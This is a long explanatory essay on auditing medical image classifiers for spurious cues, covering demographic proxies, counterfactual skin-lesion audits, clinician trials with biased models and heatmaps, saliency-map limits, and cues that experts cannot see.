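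### Traces of who the patients are

Hill and colleagues trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans or beer. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, an article on the language people use about AI, describes the bean predictions as moderately accurate and notes that they came with equally spurious saliency maps. A knee X-ray doesn't show what a person eats, so the accuracy must have come from something other than a direct sign of diet.

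The networks most likely relied on demographic differences between patients. Diet varies with age, sex, ethnic background and region, and networks can detect several of these in medical images. Badgeley and colleagues predicted patients' age, sex and body mass index from hip X-rays better than chance. DeGrave cites work in which networks identified sex from photographs of the retina, which eye doctors find difficult, and race from several kinds of scan. The networks could also have detected which clinic took each X-ray, which would help them predict diet if the clinics served people who ate differently.

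The case is useful because predicting from a knee X-ray whether someone eats beans is plainly absurd, and nobody was going to use the model. If the label had been "responds well to physiotherapy", the same accuracy and heatmaps might have been mistaken for a discovery about knees.

Cues about patient demographics can also remain predictive at another hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could tell men from women in both of their COVID-19 datasets. If men tested positive more often in both datasets, a detector could gain accuracy on either one from sex alone, without finding anything in the lungs.

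A model can perform differently across patient groups without using a population cue. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax detectors performed differently for men and women, and *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traced much of this gap to chest drains, which were more common in one sex than the other. When the researchers balanced the drains, the gap was no longer significant. This is further evidence that such detectors rely on drains. An overseer who saw only the gap might have looked for differences in anatomy, or collected more X-rays from the lower-scoring group, without correcting the imbalance in drains.

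### Why the auditors' cue was different

Professional auditors rely mainly on an item's effect on net income, which is part of what makes the item matter to people who use the accounts. By contrast, whether a lung has collapsed does not depend on whether anyone has put in a drain. The auditors' cue is also available to the first person who examines the accounts, and it would mean much the same at another company.

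In the medical cases, the cue was correlated with the label because of how hospitals work or how somebody assembled the images. Several of the researchers had to record information missing from the dataset, such as which patients had drains, to discover this.

Models that used the wrong cues didn't always rely on just one. The hip-fracture network seems to have drawn on a range of variables, so an overseer who objected only to models that rely on one cue could have approved it and rejected the auditors.

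## Can experts tell a good cue from a bad one when shown an explanation?

Researchers found most of the faults in medical AI by comparing hospitals or by testing a cue they already suspected. An overseer who has no second hospital to compare with and no suspected cue to test could instead show an expert what the model responds to and ask whether it makes medical sense. This worked fairly well when two dermatologists spent many hours comparing altered pictures, but badly when clinicians had to make a diagnosis with a heatmap shown beside the patient's X-ray.

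### Two versions of every mole

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) audited five programs that classify moles and similar marks as malignant or benign from a picture. The team included some of the researchers who had exposed flaws in the COVID-19 detectors. Two of the programs, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, were smartphone apps. DeepDerm was a reproduction of a well-known academic model, and ModelDerm was a 2018 academic model whose later version was approved for use in Europe. The fifth was a smaller version of the program that won a melanoma competition in 2020. Developers of some other well-known programs declined to share their models.

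The researchers narrowed the task to telling melanomas from harmless marks that resemble them. They used 20,260 pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows the deeper layers of the skin, and 889 ordinary photographs.

The researchers trained ten image generators, one for each combination of program and kind of picture. Each generator takes a picture and a target score and produces an altered picture. It is trained to make the altered picture look real, to get the target score from the audited program, and to be able to turn the altered picture back into roughly the original, which keeps the changes small. The researchers could then make two versions of each original, one that the program classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. If the malignant version has a darker mole and more brown spots on the surrounding skin, the program probably uses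 both cues.

A generator can also introduce changes that have nothing to do with the program. DeGrave, Cai and their colleagues started from a technique that pushed each altered picture to resemble real pictures that already received the target score. If those pictures shared a feature that the program ignored, the generator might add it anyway. The researchers changed the training so that an altered picture only had to resemble real pictures in general. They also compared the two altered versions with each other instead of with the original, so any change the generator made to every picture would appear in both.

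Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, first removed pictures with visible glitches, and the researchers dropped any pair that did not fall on opposite sides of the program's threshold. If a mole failed for one program, they dropped it for all five, so every program was judged on the same 192 moles. The dermatologists then looked for the differences within the remaining 960 pairs.

The dermatologists worked separately, without knowing which program a pair came from or which picture the program had called malignant. For each pair, they said which picture looked more like a melanoma and then recorded every difference they could see. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The team merged these descriptions into a list of standard terms for the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could still type in anything new. With a fixed checklist, they could have recorded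 only the cues that somebody had thought to include. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so at that rate the whole set would have taken each dermatologist 24 hours.

### Checking one cue by changing the colour

The dermatologists often noted that one picture in a pair had pinker skin, including in 42 per cent of the dermatoscope pairs for the competition program. But a generated picture may differ from its partner in several ways, and a person could misjudge which difference mattered.

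For most of the cues, such as an irregular network of pigment in a mole, the researchers had no reliable way to change one feature of a real picture without changing others. Colour was an exception because software can shift it by an exact amount. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope pictures in a range of directions, enough for a person to see but not enough to make the pictures look implausible, and ran the programs again.

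The scores moved in the directions the dermatologists' notes had implied. A pinker tint made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant. The largest change was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. The colour shift resembled the correction that a digital camera makes automatically, so a different camera or lamp might change a program's answer about the same mole.

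This is good evidence that the procedure can identify a real influence and its direction, but weaker evidence about the other cues, which nobody tested this way. It also shows that how often a difference turns up is a poor measure of how strongly it influences a program. The dermatologists noted pinkness most often for the competition program, but the colour shift affected DeepDerm most.

### Familiar, spurious and arguable cues

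The cues fell into three groups, depending on what dermatologists could say in their favour.

| Cue | Effect on the programs | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker mole | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermatoscope pictures | Dermatologists use it |
| More colours in the mole | Usually more malignant | Dermatologists use it |
| Pinker or differently lit picture | More benign or more malignant, depending on the program | Almost certainly spurious |
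| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | More benign or more malignant, depending on the program | Arguable: may signal age or sun exposure |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually more benign in dermatoscope pictures, sometimes more malignant in photographs | Arguable: may signal the part of the body |
| Prominent skin grooves | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Arguable: may signal body part, age or sun exposure |

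The darkness of the mole was the most common difference for every program and appeared in most of the pairs. Some programs also used signs that dermatologists specifically look for, such as an irregular pigment network or a bluish-white film over the mole. So the programs had learned a good deal of ordinary dermatology, along with other things.

Colour balance is a spurious cue because it depends on the camera and the lighting, which have no bearing on whether a mole is cancerous. It also pushed different programs in opposite directions, which fits this view because an accident in collecting the training pictures could push a program in either direction.

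In ordinary photographs, the second most common difference was in the skin around the mole, which was consistently darker in the malignant version. This was most prominent for the competition program, whose training pictures showed only light skin. The generator could not separate dark skin from dim lighting, so the audit could not show which of the two the program responds to. Either would be unacceptable, because a program that responds to skin tone will tend to give darker-skinned people more alarming scores, and one that responds to lighting may have the same effect indirectly, since manufacturers often tune cameras to reproduce light skin well.

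Experts can recognise a doubtful cue without knowing where it came from. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a program's training set may have contained many melanomas that happened to be on hairy skin. That would explain why hair sometimes made a program more likely to rate a photograph as malignant. It can't explain the dermatoscope pictures, where hair usually had the opposite effect. Such explanations are easy to think of, but testing this one would require counting the hairy pictures in the training set.

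### What would settle the brown spots?

No established guideline for diagnosing melanoma mentions brown spots on the surrounding skin. But such spots may indicate that a patient is older or has spent a lot of time in the sun, and sun exposure raises the risk of melanoma. A dermatologist could reasonably defend the cue or object to it.

In a hypothetical example, a clinic has confirmed diagnoses for 2,000 suspicious marks, half from patients over 60 and half from patients under 40.

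| Patients | Melanomas among marks with brown spots nearby | Melanomas among marks without |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 60 of 600 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Under 40 | 2 of 100 (2%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| All | 62 of 700 (8.9%) | 58 of 1,300 (4.5%) |

With the age groups combined, marks with spots nearby are about twice as likely to be melanomas, but within each age group the spots make no difference. In this clinic, they predict melanoma only because older people have more of them, so a program given the patient's age could ignore them. Using the spots would help a phone app that has only the picture, but getting the user's age would help it more. If the melanoma rate among the over-60s were instead 12 per cent with spots and 7 per cent without, the spots would add some information beyond age, perhaps about sun exposure, and there would be a case for keeping them.

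The clinic's figures would also help to judge whether brown spots should make a malignant diagnosis more or less likely. In the audit, the spots made some programs' predictions more malignant and others' more benign. At this clinic, a program that counted them as evidence of a benign growth would be wrong. Another clinic might see many older people with harmless age-related growths, and there the spots could point towards a benign diagnosis. Two programs that use brown spots in opposite ways may therefore each reflect a real pattern in their own training pictures.

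The remaining step is to check how heavily the program relies on the cue. A tester would add spots to real pictures, or remove them, and see how much the predicted risk changed. At the invented clinic, the risk differs by about four percentage points between patients with and without spots, before accounting for age. A program whose estimate rose by 30 points when spots were added would be relying on them far too much, even though it correctly linked them to higher risk.

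Dermatologists can say that brown spots might be a proxy for age, and so identify which patients to count, but they can't get those counts by looking at more explanations.

### Limits of the audit

The programs are old (one dates from 2018 and another copies a winner from 2020), so the list of cues may not describe the skin-cancer programs that people use now. The five also performed poorly, or at least erratically. None did satisfactorily on 282 other photographs that the researchers knew were not in any program's training data, although these probably included unusually hard cases. A better program might use fewer strange cues. The procedure itself should work on newer programs if the auditor has access to the model.

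The audit also relied on only two dermatologists, who could record only what they could see and name. A program might respond to a texture that no person notices, and the researchers acknowledge that the way people usually describe images could have hidden such patterns. An audit like this could also miss anything rare in the chosen pictures, such as a patch on the skin, so it can't replace direct tests of objects such as ink and rulers.

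The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023), presents the method as a general framework, and other groups have built similar ones. According to the review *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, Lang and colleagues (2024) used a generator to find the visual features a classifier relied on in eye photographs and chest X-rays. Their method was not designed to show causation. The review notes that experts from several disciplines must interpret the results because social factors can complicate them.

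Image generators have improved as well. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) made healthy eye scans look diseased, and diseased ones look healthy, using a diffusion model, which builds a picture by gradually removing noise. Experts could not tell the generated colour photographs of the back of the eye from real ones, but they could pick out generated cross-sections of the retina more often than chance.

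Making counterfactuals more realistic may make them less useful for an audit. To get meaningful changes, Ilanchezian and colleagues guided the generator partly with a second classifier, which they had trained to resist small manipulations of the image. It was less accurate than the ordinary classifier but better at guiding the generator towards features of the disease. That suits their main purposes, which include training doctors and educating patients. But an auditor wants to see everything the ordinary classifier responds to, including spurious cues, and the second classifier's guidance could hide some of those. Kelly and colleagues generate counterfactuals using only the audited classifier, but they leave it to future work to test whether clinicians find them useful for auditing.

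### Clinicians with a biased assistant

Clinicians are more likely to see a prediction and a heatmap while diagnosing a patient than to spend 24 hours comparing altered pictures. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians resist a model that relies on a bad cue.

Their randomised study involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was responsible. Everybody did two cases without AI and six with it, three with a reasonably good model and three with a deliberately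 biased one. The researchers gave 226 participants heatmaps with the predictions and the other 231 the predictions alone.

According to the trial registration on the website Syfrah, each participant was shown a model with one of three biases. One model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Another did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. The third did so for COPD whenever the X-ray had been processed with a particular image filter. Each model's predictions for the other two diseases were normal. Participants did not know which kind of model they were seeing, and a heatmap appeared only when the model's score for a disease was above 50 out of 100.

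Without AI, the participants were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points on its own and by 9.1 points with heatmaps. The heatmaps therefore recovered about two of the eleven points lost, which could easily be chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heatmaps may still have a modest benefit, but they are very unlikely to fully offset the harm from a biased model.

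Some of the heatmaps were very odd. One, shown in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, came from a model that the team had trained to recognise age but presented as a pneumonia detector. The heatmap highlighted the collarbones, ribs and spine, where age affects bone density, and mostly left out the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have.

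Part of the trouble may be that a heatmap can mark the bones but can't show that the model gives a high score to everybody over 80. A filter changes the whole X-ray, so there is no particular place to mark. Clinicians would have had to notice the pattern across patients, and each participant saw only three cases from the biased model. Sarah Jabbour, the first author, focuses on skill, saying that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey.

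The clinicians judged written cases. With real patients, they might have done better because they could have ordered another test or asked a colleague, but they would have had less time. The result seems to apply to the ordinary use of heatmaps in a busy hospital, but much less to a planned audit, in which the experts know they are looking for faults and see many cases from the same model.

Later work is mixed. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with its predictions and 88.5 per cent with saliency maps as well, but the gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. That agrees with the Michigan result that most of the benefit comes from the prediction, although the neurosurgeons' AI was not deliberately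 biased. In another study in the review, with 118 people who were not medical experts, counterfactual images did better than two kinds of heatmap on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, people can be satisfied with an explanation without being able to find the fault in it.

Some results are more encouraging. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* tested a program that recognises genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the program was wrong, users who saw explanations lost more confidence than users who saw only its answer (0.154 against 0.056), but the standard errors were large, so the difference may not be real. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites a study in which clinicians were better at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice when they had explanations. It also cites studies in which clinicians relied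 on the AI too much, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

Experience gives some protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to win the radiologists' trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The experiment did not include explanations, but it shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can sway radiologists even without a persuasive picture to support it.

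### Cues that nobody suspects

The clinicians in the Michigan study had no reason to suspect that age or an image filter was driving the predictions. Adebayo and colleagues had already examined this problem for developers. In their example, an engineer receives a finished model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, without knowing that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the picture.

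To imitate this, they planted cues in training pictures of hands, knees and dogs. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a slight blur of the background. They then added the cue to pictures to which the trained model had given a label other than the one linked with the cue. If more than 85 per cent switched to the linked label, they counted the model as relying on the cue. They compared these models with sound ones, for which fewer than 10 per cent of the pictures switched.

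They tried three kinds of explanation: saliency maps, concept scores, and lists of the training pictures that most influenced an answer. Concept scores measure how strongly a label depends on an idea, such as "hospital tag" or "wrist", that the user chooses and illustrates with example pictures.

With all three kinds of explanation, users had to know where to look. A map could reveal the tag only if the user chose a picture with a tag and asked about the label linked to it. A concept score for the tag existed only if the user had thought to test for tags, and the scores for legitimate parts of the hand gave no hint of a problem. The list of influential pictures was full of tags only when the user started with a tagged picture.

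In their study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. These are the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Model with planted cue, no warning | Model with planted cue, warning |
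|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Even without a warning, explanations made people less enthusiastic about the faulty model, but the median rating went no lower than 3, the middle of the scale. The typical participant hesitated but did not reject the model. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores tended to reject it. The concept scores could help because someone had already included the planted cue in the list of concepts.

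A general warning that an AI can be wrong seems to make people more alert, but it does not identify which cue is at fault. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 per cent of participants who knew that the AI could be wrong reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6 per cent of those who did not know. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly.

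Saliency maps have a further problem. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same pictures. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information. The third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark, because their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped predicting the label. Networks trained on the second version scored about 0.89 whether or not the watermark predicted the label.

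The researchers then put the watermark on test pictures and applied five mapping methods to all the networks. The maps highlighted the watermark in every case, even for networks trained on pictures without watermarks. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in how brightly that area lit up, while whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained at most 3 per cent. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detecting filter, which doesn't use the network at all.

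Lapuschkin and colleagues had used one of the five methods, with the same settings, in the horse study, so a highlighted watermark is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2019. Their conclusion still holds because they also tested the watermark directly. Their maps also differed between two programs given the same horse pictures, and the watermark's conspicuousness alone can't easily explain that difference. When Clark and colleagues measured brightness, they treated evidence for and against a label alike, so they may have discarded information that a careful reader of the maps could have used. Still, an expert who sees a conspicuous object highlighted can't tell from the map whether the model relies on it.

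### Two mistakes to expect

An expert who approves familiar cues and rejects the rest will sometimes accept a familiar cue that the model is misusing. On dermatoscope pictures, which it had never trained on, ModelDerm, for example, treated darker moles as more likely to be benign, and this contributed to its missing at least one melanoma. Most dermatologists would have been satisfied if told only that it relied on how dark a mole was, and a saliency map centred on the mole would have looked sensible. The paired pictures exposed the mistake because they showed in which direction the cue changed the model's prediction.

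This is different from an error based on a good cue. Scanoma classified one benign mole as malignant partly because it was dark and had an irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the research team said they would have been worried about the mole and taken a biopsy.

A larger study used chest X-rays to test whether a sensible-looking map is a good sign. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from the NIH and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, each about whether one X-ray showed one abnormality. For every decision, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest, where a doctor would expect the evidence to be.

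One network's maps concentrated on the chest at every site, whether the network was right or wrong. When it reported an abnormality, the map's concentration on the chest was no better than guessing at separating correct reports from false alarms at the NIH and Stanford (AUCs of 0.48 and 0.49). In Hanoi it was somewhat informative (0.62), but less so than the network's confidence (0.69). False alarms made up 56.6 per cent of the network's positive reports in Hanoi. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it to 50.3 per cent. At the NIH, selecting reports by their maps slightly increased the false-alarm rate.

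Chapagai and colleagues used a formula in place of a radiologist, who might notice that a map highlights the wrong part of the lung. Their result still shows that a map highlighting the chest is not enough to establish that the model used a good cue.

Experts can also make the opposite mistake and reject a sound cue because it is unfamiliar. A doctor might have done this with some of the neonatal nurses' signs of infection. Brown spots could be a similar case, since a reviewer following the published guidelines would have to mark them as irrelevant.

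The skin-cancer audit hints that this mistake could do harm. Of the five programs, Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which picture in a pair looked more malignant, on both kinds of picture, but other programs were more accurate. The competition program did better than Scanoma on ordinary photographs, although it had not trained on any. An overseer who chose the program that judged most like a dermatologist would therefore have chosen a less accurate one. The better programs may just have been better at using familiar cues, so this doesn't prove that their accuracy came from unfamiliar ones.

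Measures meant to stop people from trusting a faulty model can make them distrust a sound one instead. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw no explanation gave the sound model a median rating of 4 without a warning and 3 with one. Their median rating of the faulty model was 4 with or without the warning.

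## What if the cue is real but no human expert uses it?

A dermatologist who rejects brown spots because no guideline mentions them assumes that the guidelines list every useful cue. Research on knee pain suggests that such lists can be incomplete.

### Pain that the grading missed

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which comes from decades-old studies of white British people. Many patients with low grades are in severe pain, and in the United States, Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, adds to their pain, or the grade misses damage inside it. To investigate, Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a network in 2021 to predict patients' reported pain from the X-ray alone. A network trained only on the radiologists' grades would have learned to overlook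 any damage the grades miss.

They trained the network on 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on average. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap by 9 per cent, to 9.7 points. Adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 33 to 56), to 6.1 points. The network's score also accounted for more of the gap between richer and poorer patients (32 per cent, against 16 per cent for the grade).

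The network's score predicted pain better than the grade did both among Black patients and among the others, which suggests that the network wasn't just recognising Black patients and predicting more pain for them. The networks that predicted bean-eating from knee X-rays probably used a cue about who the patients were, and a similar cue here would have seemed to explain the racial gap without finding anything wrong with the knee. The researchers also trained a version without any Black patients, which could hardly have learned to link being Black with pain, and it still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but more diverse groups averaged 4.9 times as much. The researchers credit the diversity of the training data for this improvement, though some of it might come from a learned link between race and pain.

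The cue also worked fairly well at sites left out of training. When the researchers trained the network on four of the study's five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, it accounted for an average of 31 per cent of the racial gap, compared with 7 per cent for the grade. All five sites belonged to one research project, so this is a weaker test than trying the network at unrelated hospitals.

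An overseer who required the network to agree with radiologists would have rejected it. Its scores, when sorted into five levels like the grade, matched the grade only 49 per cent of the time. The network also didn't seem to be just reweighting familiar signs, because its score predicted pain about as strongly after the researchers adjusted for 19 features that radiologists had recorded. The researchers couldn't say what it was using instead. The score left most of the variation in pain unexplained, accounting for 16 per cent against the grade's 10 per cent.

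Using the score in place of the grade to decide who gets a knee replacement would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify from 11 to 22 per cent. But the study did not follow anyone through surgery, so it can't show whether the extra patients would benefit.

### Signs that experts can't point to

Eye scans provide a more extreme example. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye. The networks distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97 and estimated age to within 3.26 years on average. Eye doctors can't normally do this, so they couldn't have vetted the cues in advance. But patients' records can still show that the predictions are right, without an expert's opinion.

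But we can't tell from the records whether another model should use the same cues. Like the COVID-19 detectors, a network that diagnoses eye disease could become more accurate by using the patient's sex, without finding anything wrong with the eye.

Experts also respond to signs they can't point to. In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) showed 15 breast radiologists 120 mammograms for half a second each. A third showed a breast with a subtle abnormality, a third showed the other, normal-looking breast of a woman with an abnormality, and a third came from women with no abnormality. The radiologists rated how abnormal each image seemed and clicked where they thought an abnormality was most likely to be.

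The researchers measured performance by d′, which is zero for guessing and rises as people get better at separating two groups. The radiologists scored 1.16 for the breasts with an abnormality and 0.59 for the opposite breasts, equivalent to AUCs of roughly 0.79 and 0.66 under standard assumptions. Yet their clicks landed on the abnormality no more often than chance. In another experiment, they did better than guessing even with small patches of tissue that excluded the abnormality. The signal seemed to be in the fine texture, since removing coarse detail from the images made little difference, while removing fine detail lowered d′ from 1.06 to 0.26.

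Dense breast tissue is one possible explanation, because it is linked to cancer. Evans and colleagues found almost no correlation between the radiologists' quick ratings and other radiologists' ratings of density, but they couldn't rule density out. For the opposite breasts, someone judging by density alone would have scored about as well as the radiologists did.

Other studies support the effect but show that it is weak. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, used earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with breast cancer, including some mammograms with no visible sign of it. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, again found that radiologists did better than chance, and that looking for longer did not consistently help. But in *Reliability of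 radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists agreed poorly with each other (0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement), and only 13 were at least minimally consistent with themselves on a second viewing.

Suppose a model raised a woman's risk score because of the texture of her healthy-looking breast. A reviewer who saw a heatmap of normal tissue would probably call the cue spurious. But radiologists seem to respond to something similar themselves, although none would diagnose cancer from that impression.

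### Patterns that people can't see

Some useful cues may be invisible even to experts. Much of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a model give a wrong answer. In one well-known case, a network correctly recognised a panda in an image, then labelled it a gibbon after a change that nobody could see.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of the patterns such networks rely on are real rather than noise. These are called non-robust features because they predict the label well, but a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

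In their main experiment, they altered pictures just enough to make a network misclassify them, then labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. A dog that the network now classified as a cat, for example, was labelled "cat". They trained a second network only on these pictures, whose labels looked wrong to a person, and it usually classified ordinary pictures correctly. It had never seen a correctly labelled picture, so it must have learned about cats from the invisible changes. In one version, each kind of object always got the same wrong label, so the visible features were consistently misleading, and the network still learned the invisible ones.

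They also did the reverse, building a training set from which they had tried to remove the non-robust features. Networks trained on it were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures. So discarding whatever people can't see may make a model less accurate.

Other researchers largely reproduced these results, but some disputed what they meant. Eric Wallace pointed out that the first network had supplied the "wrong" labels, so its knowledge could have leaked into the second. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that only the non-robust features could have carried the knowledge across. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that their theory leaves out another kind of adversarial example, which exploits a blind spot in a particular network rather than a feature of the data. So a strange response to a tiny change doesn't by itself show that a network has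 found a real pattern.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that a pattern can be predictive and still be an artefact, a regular effect of how an instrument interacts with the world. When a train passes, its horn seems to drop in pitch. Someone who didn't know about the Doppler effect might think the horn itself had changed, but weather forecasters who understand the effect use it to measure how fast a storm is approaching. In Buckner's view, some non-robust features may be artefacts of how networks process images. Others may be real patterns that people can't perceive, like the colours in birds' plumage that other birds can see and most humans can't. Discarding all non-robust features would waste information, but using them without knowing their origin is risky.

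Buckner therefore wants a theory that sorts these features into types and explains which network designs produce each type. In the meantime, researchers could train very different kinds of model on the same data and see whether the same feature turns up in all of them. If it does, it is less likely to be an artefact of one design. This check can't detect a problem in the data, though, because different designs can all learn the same misleading cue, as the COVID-19 detectors probably did.

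### Known concepts, unknown concepts and shortcuts

Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, put the overseer's problem in formal terms. They divide the information in an image into three parts:

- C, the known concepts, which experts already consider relevant, such as a bone spur in an arthritic knee.
- U, the unknown concepts, which are just as relevant but which nobody has listed.
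- S, the shortcut, such as the type of scanner.

One of their examples of U comes from a model that identified flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. It had learned to use a "saber-sheath" trachea, a windpipe narrowed from side to side. The medical literature already linked this sign to the disease, but most clinicians asked to list useful features would mention over-inflated lungs instead.

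A model that may use only C can't rely on the scanner, but it can't use the windpipe either. Suppose the severity of a disease is Y = C + U, and that S always equals C in the training data. Then every prediction of the form

(1 − t) × C + U + t × S

fits the training data perfectly, whatever the value of t. A standard method that prefers small weights picks t = 0.5, which divides the weight equally between the known concept and the shortcut. For a patient with C = 4 and U = 3, the true severity is 7. If a new scanner makes S = 0, the standard model predicts 2 + 3 + 0, or 5. A model restricted to C would predict 4 if U averages zero, so the filter makes this patient's error worse.

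Wang and colleagues propose two remedies. In the first, they fit a model to the known concepts, then train a second model on the full image to predict the first model's errors. In the example, C already accounts for everything that S, the scanner type, could predict, so S doesn't help the second model predict those errors, and it learns U instead. This fails if S and U are correlated, because S then helps predict the errors too.

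The second remedy trains one model on everything but penalises it more for relying on anything outside the known concepts. If θc stands for the weights on the known concepts and θx for all the others, the penalty is

‖θx‖₁ + √(‖θx‖₁² + ‖θc‖₂²)

where the double bars measure the overall size of the weights. In the example, giving C a weight of 1 costs 1, giving S the same weight costs 2, and splitting the weight equally costs about 1.21. The cheapest choice is therefore to rely on C and ignore S. The model keeps U despite the penalty because dropping it would make the predictions worse. The researchers use the strongest penalty that doesn't significantly reduce accuracy on data like the training data.

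Both remedies were tested on photographs of 200 bird species, with added visual noise whose strength was linked to the species. The known concepts were attributes such as beak colour.

| Model | Accuracy with the noise cue | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, image only | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Known concepts only | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Image and known concepts, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| First remedy (two stages) | 75.6% | 76.0% |
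| Second remedy (penalty) | 76.0% | 75.2% |

The model restricted to known concepts avoided the shortcut but was about three percentage points less accurate on clean pictures than the first remedy. Giving a model the known concepts without a penalty helped, but the model still relied on the noise.

The results on chest X-rays were weaker. The task was to detect fluid in the lungs, and the researchers selected the training cases so that the condition was strongly linked to being male. The known concepts were features learned by a network that detects enlarged hearts. When the link between sex and the condition was reversed in the test data, every method lost a lot of accuracy, though the second remedy did better than the alternatives.

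Both remedies assume that the shortcut doesn't affect the known concepts, just as changing the scanner doesn't create a bone spur. They also assume that the shortcut adds nothing once the known concepts have been taken into account. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test either assumption without knowing what the shortcut is. The remedies still worked in the bird experiment when the assumptions were moderately violated, but the proofs cover only linear models, which add up weighted features.

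The second assumption seems likely to fail in some of the most dangerous cases. A chest drain, for example, can reveal a collapsed lung even when the usual signs are hard to see. It adds information about the label, so a model trained with the penalty would probably keep using it. Wang and colleagues accept that some shortcuts will get through this way, and say experts still need to examine whatever the model has learned beyond the known concepts.

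### Teaching the cue to people

One way to examine an unfamiliar cue is to teach it to people and see whether they improve, as novices did at sexing chicks when given a short sheet of instructions. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a chess program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from inside the program that seemed to go beyond human knowledge of chess, and found positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters studied these concepts and became better at solving such positions.

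Success in a test like this is strong evidence that a cue isn't a quirk of one network, because a grandmaster's brain doesn't share the network's internal numbers. Experts can also then examine the cue for themselves. But four players are a very small sample, and people may improve at puzzles through practice alone. A more convincing experiment would include a second group that practised for just as long on randomly chosen concepts.

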